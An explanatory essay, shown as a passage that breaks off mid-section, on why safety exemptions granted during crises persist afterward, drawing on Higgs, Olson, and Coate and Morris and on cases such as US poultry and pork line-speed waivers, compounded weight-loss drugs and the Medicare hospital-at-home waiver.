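# Why Safety Exemptions Made in a Crisis Persist After It Ends

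## What a crisis exemption is and what counts as persistence

Governments often suspend safety rules during wars, epidemics and natural disasters, usually promising to restore them afterwards. Many rules do come back, but others stay suspended after the emergency ends or return in a weaker form. Historians, economists and lawyers disagree about why.

A crisis exemption is a waiver, suspension or non-enforcement of a safety rule that an authority justifies by an emergency and presents as temporary. Firms can also make crisis exemptions by setting aside their own tests or approval steps. Suppose a country requires every river ferry to go into dry dock for a hull inspection every six months. A flood destroys two bridges, the ferries have to carry the traffic, and the transport ministry announces that operators may skip the inspection until the bridges reopen. The original rule is the safety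 requirement in force before the crisis, in this case the six-monthly inspection. Restoration means that the original rule returns in law and in practice, so the ministry must reinstate the requirement and ferries must go back into dry dock. Persistence means that the exemption or its practical effect continues after the crisis ends, in this case after the bridges reopen.

Applying this definition requires knowing when the emergency ended, and people can disagree about that in good faith or bad. In May 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 13924 directed US agencies to use their COVID-19 emergency powers to support the economic recovery as well. Someone who judged the emergency's end by infections would have called a surviving waiver persistent sooner than someone who judged it by unemployment.

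### The legal forms

The narrowest crisis exemption is a waiver for a named firm. During the pandemic, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized one company to deliver medical supplies by drone in North Carolina but kept its general restrictions on drones (Weissmann and Wallach, *Taking stock of COVID-19 deregulation*, Brookings, 2020). Agencies also grant waivers outside emergencies. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018), which draws on survey data from nine US agencies and interviews with officials at four, found that the FAA formally excuses someone from a rule hundreds and sometimes thousands of times a year, often through a public process, while the bureau that regulates alcohol and tobacco does so dozens of times a year and almost never publishes its decisions.

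A general suspension lifts a rule for a whole class. For example, the US Department of Transportation exempted truck drivers from various limits on their working hours while they were directly engaged in shipping emergency relief supplies. A driver who goes back to hauling furniture automatically falls under the limits again.

The third form leaves the rule in force and withdraws the penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) describes an agency announcing a period in which it will not pursue or punish violations. Susan Bodine, who ran enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), did this for American environmental law in her memo of 26 March 2020, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020). She told firms that the agency did not generally expect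 to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training or reporting. This held only if the EPA agreed that the pandemic had caused the lapse and the firm supplied documents on request. The policy applied retroactively from 13 March, so it covered conduct from before anyone could have read or commented on it.

Bodine's policy did not broadly waive requirements to control pollution or excuse knowing violations that a firm could have avoided, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress. The service also reported a concern that if firms stop measuring their emissions, nobody may notice when they exceed the limits that still apply. Nine states sued in May 2020, arguing that the EPA had in effect waived enforcement and exceeded its authority.

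Such suits are hard to win. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners challenged the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to act against the drugs that states used in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement action. It reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources and its chances of success, and that its refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict. The presumption does not hold where Congress has set guidelines for the agency to follow. Nielson found that very few of the decisions he studied reach a court. He thought abuse was most likely where an agency acts unprompted, on opaque standards and without public comment.

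Non-enforcement is therefore hard for outsiders to challenge, and it leaves no trace in the text of the rule. It is also easy to end, since the agency only has to resume enforcing the rule. Brookings similarly said that few of the pandemic measures would be difficult for a new administration to reverse quickly.

### Three kinds of persistence

The simplest kind of persistence is when the authority renews the exemption or makes it permanent. For example, a ministry might extend its exemption of ferries from hull inspections each quarter, or the legislature might delete the inspection requirement from the statute. By mid-2020, Michigan and Oklahoma were already working to make permanent their temporary permission for restaurants to sell alcohol to go. Selling alcohol to go is very different from skipping a hull inspection, but the legal path is the same. Representative Chip Roy of Texas introduced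 a bill to make the federal coronavirus waivers permanent as a group, with commissions to recommend which rules should return. This kind of persistence is easy to find because someone has to sign the renewal or the change in law.

A rule can also return on paper without being enforced. For example, the ministry might cancel the exemption but send no one to check the docks. The economic historian Robert Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, calls benign neglect of enforcement a time-honoured way for regulators to gut a regulation that stays formally in force. A researcher who reads only the statute book will count such a rule as restored. Detecting the lack of enforcement takes records of inspections, penalties and ferries actually in dock.

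The EPA policy ended in law on 31 August 2020, the date set by a memorandum that the agency posted in its *COVID-19 Enforcement and Compliance Resources* (2020) on 29 June. But only monitoring data from after August could show whether firms went back to monitoring as they had before. Bodine had said that the agency expected full compliance once the policy ended, but that it did not generally plan to ask firms to catch up on missed monitoring due at intervals of less than three months. The permanent loss of those measurements is a lasting effect of the exemption, but it is not persistence if the next measurement took place on time.

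Finally, the rule may return in a weaker form. For example, the ministry may bring back inspections but require them only every twelve months, or let operators do them with their own staff. This kind is the easiest to miss because the rule keeps its name and its place in the code, and officials can truthfully announce that inspections have resumed. The kinds can also occur together, as when a ministry brings back a yearly inspection and then doesn't enforce it.

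### Higgs's ratchet effect

The best-known theory of what crises leave behind is the ratchet effect, which Higgs set out at length in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). His claim is that governments withdraw crisis measures only in part, so that each crisis leaves a residue. Higgs divides an episode into five phases:

1. Pre-crisis normality. Interest groups block one another's proposals, and government grows slowly.
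2. Expansion. A frightened public demands that officials do something, the usual objections give way, and measures that had waited for years pass quickly.
3. Maturity. Officials make the emergency programmes work passably well, and people adjust to them. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s regarded the military draft much as they regarded the risk of being hit by a drunk driver.
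4. Retrenchment. The emergency fades and the public expects the burdens to end, but those who run the programmes or profit from them defend what they hold.
5. Post-crisis normality. Growth resumes from a higher level. Some agencies, laws and court rulings survive, and so does a changed view of what government may do.

In this scheme, the residue is measured against the trend, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose an index of government stands at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year. A five-year crisis drives it up to 160, after which it falls back to 125. Without the crisis, the index would have reached about 110, so the residue is about 15, not the 25 obtained by comparing it with the starting level.

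Higgs's example of a residue with a new purpose is the War Finance Corporation, which steered capital to priority industries during the First World War. After the armistice, its managing director and others turned it towards financing American exports to Europe. *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (Higgs, 1985) offers two hypotheses to explain such cases. The first is that governments expand their powers in a crisis, rather than simply tax and buy what they need, because commands hide the cost from the public. The second is that they do not fully retreat because living under the new powers changes what people think government should do. Higgs did not claim that crises cause all growth in government. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, a study of 69 countries, gives the theory some support. It found signs that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent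 whichever party governs next.

Higgs built the theory to explain the growth of government power, whereas a safety exemption withdraws a rule. On his index, the ferry ministry's announcement would count, if at all, as a reduction in government power. The shape of his curve still applies if the vertical axis instead measures the gap between what operators do and what the original rule requires. That gap is small before the flood, jumps when the ministry suspends inspections, and falls when the bridges reopen. A ratchet has occurred if the gap settles above the level it would have reached without the flood.

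The trend also matters because a rule can loosen during a crisis for unrelated reasons. The Trump administration published weaker tailpipe emission standards for cars in April 2020, and someone who compared only the rules before and after the pandemic would count them as a pandemic exemption that persisted. Brookings instead classes them as a long-held policy goal that officials achieved during the pandemic with little or no adjustment for it.

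The causes in Higgs's account fit exemptions less well than the curve does. Gains are still concentrated and risks scattered, since each ferry operator saves a dockyard bill while each passenger bears a slightly higher chance of drowning. But in Higgs's account, retrenchment begins because the public tires of burdens it can feel, such as controls and conscription, and passengers do not feel an uninspected hull. This suggests that pressure to restore a safety rule may be weaker. On the other hand, several of his residues were organizations with staff and budgets to defend, whereas an exemption employs nobody, and the ministry's hull inspectors have every reason to want their rule back.

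Higgs's point about changed beliefs needs the most revision to apply to exemptions. He relies on a public that learns to expect more from government, which cannot explain why people would come to accept fewer rules. But people could also get used to having fewer rules. One reader made this point in a comment on a 2020 Econlib post that discussed Higgs's evidence alongside pandemic deregulation. The reader hoped that people would grow so used to their new options that politicians would find it inconvenient to remove them, and that the ratchet might for once do some good. A blog comment is not evidence, but it describes a plausible mechanism for exemptions that does not require anybody to want bigger government.

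Legal form also matters in the adapted version. Higgs ranks what a crisis can leave behind by potency, from new personnel at the bottom, through new policies, agencies and statutes, to new court decisions at the top. A memo like Bodine's ranks near the bottom, well below a legislature's rewrite of the ferry statute, and a theory of why exemptions last has to account for that difference.

### Two cautions

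Some exemptions should outlast the crisis. Justified retention means keeping an exemption because evidence shows that the original rule was not needed. The pandemic produced reasonable candidates, especially in telemedicine. American agencies made it easier for doctors to treat patients by video, including patients they had never met and patients in other states, and Brookings cites a case for keeping many of those changes.

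It is hard to decide what counts as evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Some members of Congress argued that if medicine and transport had functioned well under the waivers, the underlying rules should go. That argument has some force for telemedicine, because patients use it constantly and problems would show up fairly soon. It has very little for ferry hulls, because a rule against rare disasters can be worth keeping even though most months without it pass safely. Nielson suggests a better procedure, in which an agency that keeps granting similar requests to be excused from a rule treats them as a presumptive signal to review the rule and perhaps change the law for everyone. Repeated requests do not show that a rule is useless, since firms also ask to be excused from rules that are merely expensive, so the review is what justifies keeping an exemption. An exemption that continues without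 review does not count as justified retention, even if the rule later turns out to have been pointless.

The examples may also make persistence look more common than it is, because writers who study it collect exemptions that persisted and have little to write about those that ended on schedule. The EPA policy ended in under six months. By mid-2020, attempts to list the pandemic's deregulatory measures ran into the hundreds, and the vast majority were framed as temporary, many with expiry dates. A few notorious survivors from a group that size would point to a low rate of persistence.

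### The proposed mechanisms

Explanations for persistence fall into eight groups, and several can apply to the same exemption. Firms that save money under an exemption lobby to keep it. Some also invest in equipment or methods that only make sense while the rule is relaxed, which makes going back expensive. Agencies may keep the power to waive rules after the need for it has passed. Public attention moves elsewhere, and if the exemption has no expiry date, nothing forces a decision. Years without an accident, and near misses, start to look like proof that the rule was unnecessary. Staff who remember the rule's purpose retire or change jobs. Inspectors leave and safety records stop, so an authority that wants to restore the rule no longer can. A firm that restores a safeguard before its competitors do pays a cost that they avoid. Companies that relax AI safeguards (the tests, limits, monitors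 and approval steps that keep an AI system from causing harm) could face the same problem.

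## Firms that gain from an exemption lobby to keep it

Firms that gain from an exemption usually lobby harder than the people it puts at risk. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that small groups whose members each have a lot to gain organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Olson points out that most political victories benefit people who did nothing to win them. If the ferry ministry drops its hull inspection for good, every operator saves the dockyard bill, including any that gave nothing to the campaign, so each would rather let the others pay. An operator is more likely to pay anyway if it stands to gain a lot and its own money could change the outcome. In a small group of large firms, each may have enough to gain and enough influence to contribute, and the firms can see who is not contributing. In a large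 group of people who each have little at stake, members know that one contribution will make no noticeable difference, so almost nobody contributes, even if the group as a whole stands to lose more than the firms gain.

Suppose four ferry operators each save $500,000 a year by skipping inspections, for a total of $2 million. The ferries carry 400,000 people, and skipping inspections raises each person's chance of drowning by one in a million per year. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the added risk costs each passenger $10 a year and all of them $4 million, so the inspections are worth keeping. Suppose also that a $300,000 lobbying campaign raises the chance that the ministry keeps the exemption by 70 percentage points. The campaign is worth 0.7 × $500,000 = $350,000 to each operator in the first year alone, so any one of them would gain by paying for all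 of it. A passenger who gives $20 to a counter-campaign spends twice the $10 a year they stand to gain and barely affects the result. The exemption is therefore likely to survive, at a net cost to society of $2 million a year.

Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson argued that they do so by offering members something non-members can't get, such as insurance, or by compelling people to join, as some unions did. So he would expect unionized slaughterhouse workers to resist an exemption more strongly than ferry passengers would.

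### Why the firms had not already won

One objection to using Olson's theory to explain persistence is that the four operators would have saved the same $500,000 before the flood. If they are strong enough to make the ministry keep the exemption, they should have been strong enough to make it abolish the inspection years earlier. The theory explains who organizes, but a flood changes neither the number of operators nor the size of their dockyard bills. Lobbying can explain persistence only if the exemption itself changes something.

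An exemption changes what firms know. Before the flood, an operator could only estimate what it would save by keeping its ferries out of dry dock. After a year without inspections, it can see the savings in its accounts, and it has operating records that it could not have collected while the rule was in force.

An exemption also helps the firms that benefit from it find one another. A waiver programme, for example, produces a list of holders, who share an interest in keeping their waivers and face the same deadline. Sometimes the exemption creates the business itself, so there was nobody to lobby for it before the crisis.

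Finally, operators who ask for an end to inspections in normal times are seeking a gain, but once they have an exemption and have budgeted for the extra income, restoring inspections imposes a loss. In experiments, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It is less clear that companies do so, but officials may well be sensitive to the difference, because restoring a rule can mean cancelled sailings and layoffs for which voters will blame them. Operators may also lose money they have already spent, as in the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris's model of firms that invest to suit a temporary policy.

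### Faster slaughter lines

The waivers that let US slaughterhouses exceed line-speed limits are a well-documented case of firms seeking to keep and widen a temporary exemption. But the waiver programme began before the pandemic, and its legal basis was to allow experiments, not to respond to an emergency. The case is therefore better evidence about lobbying than about the effect of a crisis.

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) inspects every chicken carcass and limits how fast the birds may pass its inspectors. According to its proposed rule *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), FSIS set up a pilot programme in 1997 in which company employees took over sorting carcasses, and twenty chicken plants in it ran at up to 175 birds a minute. FSIS then proposed 175 as the limit for any plant that adopted the new system.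 After public comment, it set the limit at 140 in its final rule of 2014 but gave the twenty pilot plants waivers to continue at 175. Its regulations allow waivers "for limited periods" so that plants can test new procedures.

In September 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, petitioned FSIS for a waiver system that would let plants run at any speed at which they could control contamination. FSIS denied the petition in January 2018 because it already had procedures for granting waivers. But in the same reply it said it would consider requests from other plants to run at up to 175 birds per minute, which gave the industry much of what it had asked for.

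FSIS granted more waivers in April 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading through meat plants, but it says that every request it answered that month had arrived between August 2019 and 21 February 2020. It had stopped taking new requests on 20 March, saying it would soon have enough fast plants to decide whether to change the rule for everyone. The pandemic may have affected how quickly officials signed the waivers, but the companies had wanted them well before it. By 2024 the plants with waivers produced 33 per cent of the country's young chickens.

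The United Food and Commercial Workers International Union (UFCW), which represents meatpacking workers, sued in July 2020. It argued that FSIS had granted the waivers without considering injuries to workers and without the public notice and comment that the law requires for new rules. In January 2022 the court sent the waivers back to FSIS for review, at the agency's own request. FSIS then required the plants to submit monthly worker-safety data and hired outside researchers to study them. In March 2023 it issued modified waivers that still let 49 of the 50 plants run their lines at up to 175, and the suit ended the next month. FSIS later extended the waivers to 15 January 2025 so that the researchers could finish.

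In 2019 FSIS abolished the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for pork plants that joined a new inspection system. The UFCW sued, and in March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because the agency had invited comments on worker safety and then ignored them. According to the agency's parallel proposal on pork (FSIS 2026), it announced a "time-limited trial" in November 2021, and in 2022 it allowed six plants to run at maximum speeds between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour. Those six slaughtered about 19 per cent of the country's market hogs in 2024. The first data from the trial were insufficient to show how speed affected workers, so in February 2024 FSIS changed the terms to collect better data and continued the trial.

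### What the worker-safety study found

In *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) examined 1,047 workers at eleven chicken plants whose lines ran at 140 to 175 birds a minute. They measured how hard and how often the workers used their hands and found that 81 per cent were at high risk of musculoskeletal disorders such as carpal tunnel syndrome, according to a standard index. Forty per cent of the workers reported moderate to severe work-related pain in the past year, and 44 per cent of those had not told a supervisor or the plant nurse.

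The risk and the pain were no greater at the plants with faster lines. The risk depended on piece rate, the number of birds or parts each worker handles in a minute, which for most jobs was similar at fast and slow plants. If seven people hang the birds on a line that runs at 140 a minute, each handles 20. At 175 a minute, each of the seven would handle 25, but nine people would each handle slightly fewer than 20. Harris-Adamson and colleagues attributed the similar risk partly to the faster plants having more workers on some jobs, slower speeds at particular workstations, or both.

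The result therefore depends on staffing, and plants whose waivers required them to take part in research may have staffed their lines more generously than they otherwise would have. The result also comes from comparing different plants rather than following the same plants before and after they sped up.

Both sides found support in the study. The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation* stressed that line speed did not affect the risk, while acknowledging that plants needed enough extra workers to offset the higher piece rate. Acting Labor Secretary Julie Su took the study to mean that faster lines do create risk, which plants could reduce with more workers and good ergonomic plans, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement from Acting Labor Secretary on USDA study’s worker safety data* (2025). FSIS said at the time that line speed was not the leading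 factor in the risk, according to MEAT+POULTRY's *FSIS publishes new details on line speeds, worker safety risks* (2025), which also reported a companion study's finding that 46 per cent of pork workers were at increased risk.

### From waiver to proposed rule

The waivers were due to expire within days of the study's publication, but FSIS extended them so that USDA's incoming leadership could read the results. On 17 March 2025 the department announced a further extension and said it would begin writing rules to raise the speeds permanently. Fidelity's *Trump administration aims to make faster meat processing permanent* quotes the department as saying that the extension would let plants "meet demand without excessive government interference". From that day, chicken plants no longer had to submit the worker-safety data required under the 2023 settlement. The settlement had also set a fixed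 end date for the waivers, which now last until the rulemaking ends.

In February 2026 FSIS proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute for all chicken plants under the newer inspection system, and no numerical limit for hog plants under the equivalent system. Inspectors could still slow a line that they could not inspect properly. The chicken proposal drops the criteria that a plant had to meet to get a waiver, which were a year's compliance under the system, an adequate record on *Salmonella* and no recent enforcement action. Much of the evidence for faster lines comes from plants that met these criteria, but the rule would also allow faster lines at plants that might not have met them.

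Both rules were still proposals when the White House published its 2026 list of planned regulations, and their comment period ended on 20 April, according to Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions*. The legal limit is still 140 birds a minute, but a third of the country's chickens come from plants that are exempt from it.

The industry's argument on food safety is fairly strong. Federal data on 97 chicken plants from 2018 and 2019 showed no significant increase in *Salmonella* at the plants with waivers. Companies also say they slow their lines whenever staffing or safety requires it. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, makes a separate argument about competition, saying that plants in Canada, Germany and Brazil run at more than 200 birds a minute.

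The industry's case is weaker on worker safety. DTN's *USDA Proposes New Line Speeds Rule* (2026) quotes trade groups as saying that the studies "found no statistically significant associations between line speeds and increased worker safety risk". This is accurate, but it omits the staffing that explains the result. FSIS went further than it had a year earlier and wrote that line speeds "do not meaningfully impact worker safety". It also argued that it has no authority to regulate the safety of company employees, and it proposed to drop the yearly statement in which plants confirm that they monitor working conditions. Worker safety is the responsibility of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can act against recognized serious hazards but turned down a petition about work speeds in 2015, citing limited resources. If both rules become final, no federal agency will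 require a plant to add workers when it speeds up its line.

The UFCW argued in court that faster lines cause both sudden injuries and long-term muscle and joint damage. Later injury data are consistent with this but don't prove it. The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026), which some of the 2025 study's researchers helped to write, compared 44 plants that received waivers with 91 that did not. The waiver plants reported higher injury rates in every year from 2017 to 2023. Among production workers' overexertion injuries in 2023, repetitive motion accounted for 53 per cent at waiver plants and 34 per cent elsewhere. But the gap already existed in 2017, before FSIS opened the waivers to more plants, so these plants may have differed for other reasons. The 2017 baseline is also imperfect, because eighteen of the plants that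 later held waivers had been in the pilot and could already run at 175 birds per minute. Better-managed plants may also record more of their injuries.

### How much of this was lobbying

The companies' gains are large and concentrated, as Olson's theory requires. FSIS's middle estimate for the poultry rule is a net benefit of $184 million a year, with 58 plants speeding up. That is about $3 million per plant if the companies keep all of it. For pork, its middle estimate is that the industry gets $262 million a year in benefits against $10 million in costs.

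Poultry companies also have political access. Pilgrim's Pride, the second-largest US poultry processor, gave $5 million to President Trump's 2025 inauguration, more than any other donor, according to Popular Information's *Massive giveaway to Trump donors buried in obscure government document*, an article about a rule on contracts with chicken farmers. The donation shows that one company could bear alone the kind of cost that Olson thought would deter members of a large group, though not what the company received in return.

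Other facts suggest lobbying was not the whole cause. FSIS had wanted a limit of 175 before the industry's petition, and the pork trial began under President Biden, whose administration had closer ties to unions. Officials who believed the faster lines were safe could have kept the waivers without much persuasion. The industry also had a trade association and knew what it wanted before FSIS widened the waivers, so it did not need the waivers to get organized.

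The waivers did provide evidence. In 2014 FSIS decided against allowing 175 birds per minute because it wanted to see how more plants coped with the new inspection system. By 2026 it had years of *Salmonella* tests from waiver plants and a worker study carried out partly inside them, and it cited both when it proposed the speed it had rejected in 2014. This is the case's best support for the idea that an exemption gives firms something they could not have had earlier.

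### Copies of weight-loss drugs

The dispute over copied weight-loss drugs began with an emergency exemption. Compounding pharmacies make drugs to order, and US law generally stops them from mass-producing copies of approved medicines, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality. The restriction eases when a drug is on the FDA's shortage list. From 2022, demand for semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) exceeded supply, and the FDA put both on the list. Compounders and online clinics built a large business selling cheaper copies.

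In October 2024 the FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over. Within days the Outsourcing Facilities Association, a trade group for large-scale compounders, sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the agency had ignored evidence that patients still could not get the drug and had skipped the required public comment. The FDA agreed to reconsider and held off enforcement in the meantime, which gave the compounders more time, though the agency reached the same conclusion in December. In February 2025 the FDA declared the semaglutide shortage over, and the association sued again. Judge Mark Pittman declined to block either decision that spring, and in May he ruled for the FDA on tirzepatide. The FDA's last grace period for compounded copies ended later that month.

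The objection that firms could have lobbied earlier is much weaker here, because few compounders had any stake in these drugs before the shortage. By the time it ended, they had customers, suppliers and a trade group ready to sue. But their opponents were even more concentrated. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, which make the approved drugs, were losing sales to the copies, and Lilly joined the tirzepatide suit on the FDA's side. Under Olson's theory, a rule should be easier to restore when the exemption hurts a few large companies than when it hurts passengers or line workers.

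The copies stayed on the market. A compounder may still change a drug when a prescriber decides that a patient needs it, and some sellers moved to non-standard doses or added ingredients such as vitamin B12, calling the result personalized. In June 2025 Novo Nordisk ended a partnership with the online clinic Hims & Hers, accusing it of mass-selling copies under the guise of personalization. Hims & Hers rejected the accusation and said it would keep offering personalized treatment. When Novo Nordisk cut its sales forecast the following month, it cited continued compounding as one reason.

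## Investment made under the relaxed rule

While a rule is suspended, firms reorganize to take advantage of the change, and changing back costs them money. Suppose each hull inspection used to keep a ferry out of service for two weeks. Once the ministry suspends inspections, an operator can schedule its ferries without gaps and sell the spare that used to fill in. It can also give up its regular slot at the dockyard and retrain the crew who prepared hulls for inspection. When the bridges reopen and inspections resume, the operator has to charter a spare ferry, cancel sailings it has already sold and find a dockyard with room. It would have faced none of these costs if the rule had stayed in force.

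### Rising costs of turning back

Path dependence means that early choices make it harder to change course later. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, borrowed the idea from economists who had studied how one technology can shut out its rivals. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds, and after a second red it rises to three quarters. The mix eventually settles at a proportion nobody can predict, and the first few draws affect it far more than the later ones. Economists call this increasing returns, because each step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely.

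Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur. High set-up costs give a firm a reason to keep the option it has already paid for. Firms also get better at using an option with practice. Some options become more valuable as others adopt them, as when employers set shifts around ferries that run day and night. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. An operator that expects the exemption to last will order ferries to suit it, and those orders make the exemption harder to end. Pierson argues that public policies work in a similar way because people acquire skills, relationships and plans that fit them. However, the evidence suggests that policies do not usually create their own support.

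The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that avoidable mistakes of this kind are common, because far-sighted investors have a reason to back the option that pays more in the long run from the start. Pierson replies that this corrective is weaker in politics. A ministry has no competitor to take its customers, voters can rarely trace a bad result to one decision, and politicians plan for the short term. He adds that political institutions tend to favour the status quo. This can work against an exemption with an expiry date, because the old rule returns unless someone acts.

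Pierson argues that money a firm has already spent under an exemption still affects its choice to fight for that exemption, even though economists advise people to ignore costs they cannot recover. The new timetable continues to bring in revenue, and going back would require new spending.

### The Coate and Morris model

In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) ask why firms that can keep a policy had not already obtained it. In their model, a policy leads firms to make investments that increase what they would pay to keep it.

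The model has one firm, two periods and two sectors, A and B. For the ferries, A could be the old timetable, with gaps for inspections, and B a timetable without those gaps. The policy, here the exemption, makes B more profitable. Moving between sectors costs s in either direction. If the firm operates in B under the policy, citizens suffer a loss C, which for the ferries would be the added risk of drowning. C is larger than the profit the policy adds in B, so in normal times the policy makes society worse off.

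In the model, the policy in period 1 is given. At the start of period 2, a policy-maker decides whether the policy will be in force, and the firm can offer him a contribution for deciding in its favour. His utility is x + W/γ, where x is his own consumption and W is society's total wealth, the firm's profit plus the citizens' net benefits. He will therefore give up γ units of society's wealth for one more unit of his own consumption. If γ is 2, a contribution of 1 will persuade him to accept a loss of up to 2 in society's wealth. The firm offers the smallest contribution that will work, provided the policy is worth that much to it.

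Suppose the firm earns 10 in A, 14 in B with the policy and 6 in B without it, and that s = 2 and C = 9. The firm will then choose B if the policy is in force and A if it is not, even when it has to pay to move. Its position at the start of period 2 affects every later step:

| | Firm has not moved (still in A) | Firm has moved (already in B) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the policy is in force | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 |
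| Profit if it is not | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Most the firm would pay for the policy | 2 | 6 |
| Society's wealth if the policy is in force | 12 − 9 = 3 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Society's wealth if it is not | 10 | 8 |
| Wealth lost through the policy | 7 | 3 |
| Smallest contribution that works | 7/γ | 3/γ |
| Policy is in force in period 2 if | γ > 3.5 | γ > 0.5 |

Once the firm has moved to B, it would pay up to 6 for the policy, compared with 2 before, an increase of 2s. One s is the cost of entering B, which it has already paid. The other is the cost of returning to A, which it avoids if the policy stays. In general, if the firm earns πA in A and πB in B under the policy, the most it would pay rises from πB − πA − s to πB − πA + s.

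Once the firm has moved, it can also persuade the policy-maker with a smaller contribution. Coate and Morris use Δ for the damage the policy does apart from moving costs, C − (πB − πA), which is 5 in this example. The minimum contribution falls from (Δ + s)/γ to (Δ − s)/γ, because ending the policy would now make the firm spend money on moving back.

The earlier exemption therefore matters only when γ is between 0.5 and 3.5. Below that range, the policy ends even if the firm has moved. Above it, the firm could have bought the policy anyway. At γ = 2, a firm that starts in A and gets the exemption in period 1 earns 12 in that period, then 14 minus a contribution of 1.5, for a total of 24.5. It would earn only 20 by staying in A, so it moves and the policy continues. Without the exemption in period 1, the firm would earn only 16.5 by moving early, so it stays in A and the policy never takes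 effect.

If s = 0, the gap disappears. Wherever the firm starts, it would pay 4, the policy would cost society 5, and the threshold is γ > 1.25. Coate and Morris conclude that policies should persist more where firms have made larger investments that they cannot recover.

The model can also include an emergency, in which citizens get an extra benefit, E, in period 1 if the firm operates in B. If E is 10, society's wealth over the two periods is 13 + 8 = 21 if the exemption ends after period 1, 13 + 5 = 18 if it persists, and 20 if there is never an exemption. The exemption is therefore worth making only if it ends. Coate and Morris show that a policy-maker who foresees that an exemption would persist may refuse a temporary measure that would have benefited everyone.

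### What the model assumes

Coate and Morris acknowledge that their theory depends on the assumption that citizens do not organize. They follow Olson's argument that each citizen has too little at stake to do so. In the example, citizens would gain 9 if the policy ended, while the firm that has moved would pay at most 6 to keep it, so organized citizens could outbid the firm. This fits what happened with the copied weight-loss drugs, where the compounders faced organized opponents and lost their exemption.

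The policy-maker must also care about money and the public. If he cared only about society's wealth, he would always end the policy, and if he cared only about himself, he would always sell it. His preferences must not depend on what happened in period 1, which rules out the case where voters see the exemption and then elect someone less open to lobbying.

When several firms benefit from the exemption, each may wait for the others to pay for lobbying. Coate and Morris find that the firms may then fail to keep the policy, even though it is worth more to them together than the lobbying costs. The firms may also share the cost and succeed. If the policy-maker has a cheaper way to help a firm, such as a direct subsidy, and there is a limit to what he will make citizens pay, he may use the subsidy and let the exemption go.

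For safety rules, the model's most restrictive assumption may be that an exemption is harmful once the emergency has passed. This excludes exemptions that society would be better off keeping. Before applying the model to a real exemption, one has to ask whether the old rule was worth keeping.

### Hospital care at home

The US hospital-at-home waiver is a good test because hospitals invested in it, lobbied for it and produced evidence about its safety. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, requires hospitals to provide nursing on the premises 24 hours a day, with a registered nurse immediately available to any patient. On 25 November 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2020) began to waive this requirement so that hospitals could treat some patients at home and free up beds during the pandemic. Each hospital had to apply for the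 waiver, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals. Medicare would pay for home treatment under the same system as an ordinary inpatient stay.

CMS replaced the on-site nurse with other safeguards. A registered nurse had to evaluate each patient once a day, in person or remotely, and nurses or paramedics had to visit twice a day, according to the American Hospital Association (2020). Hospitals also had to report safety data. CMS approved six health systems on the first day, all with long experience with this kind of care.

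The waiver was due to end with the public health emergency, which ended in 2023. Congress instead extended it five times:

| Decision | Waiver runs until | Hospitals with approval at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 (CMS) | End of the public health emergency | Six health systems |
| December 2022 (Congress) | 31 December 2024 | 313 |
| December 2024 (Congress) | End of March 2025 | 366 |
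| March 2025 (Congress) | 30 September 2025 | 391 |
| November 2025 (Congress) | 30 January 2026 | 419 |
| Early 2026 (Congress) | 2030 | 366 to 419 |

CMS (2024) counted 366 hospitals in the program in October 2024 and more than 31,000 patients treated at home by then. The American Hospital Association's *Extending the Hospital-at-Home Program* gives 419 hospitals for September 2025. Henry (2026), in *Lawmakers extend CMS hospital-at-home waiver for five years*, gives 366 again. That may be an old count, though some hospitals may also have dropped out.

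The waiver also lapsed once, during the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that the lapse left hospitals briefly short of capacity. Congress revived the waiver when the government reopened, and on 1 December the House voted unanimously to extend it for five years. Congress then passed a long extension in its 2026 spending law.

### What hospitals built, and how they lobbied

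To treat patients at home, hospitals had to buy remote monitoring equipment, arrange meal deliveries and reorganize their staff, an American Hospital Association official said in TechTarget's *What do short-term waiver extensions mean for hospital-at-home?* (2025). The association told Congress that some hospitals could need a year or more to set up before seeing their first patient at home. *Implementation of a virtual and in-person hybrid hospital-at-home model* describes how the Mayo Clinic oversaw patients in Florida and Wisconsin from a single command centre, while vendors provided supplies and in-person care.

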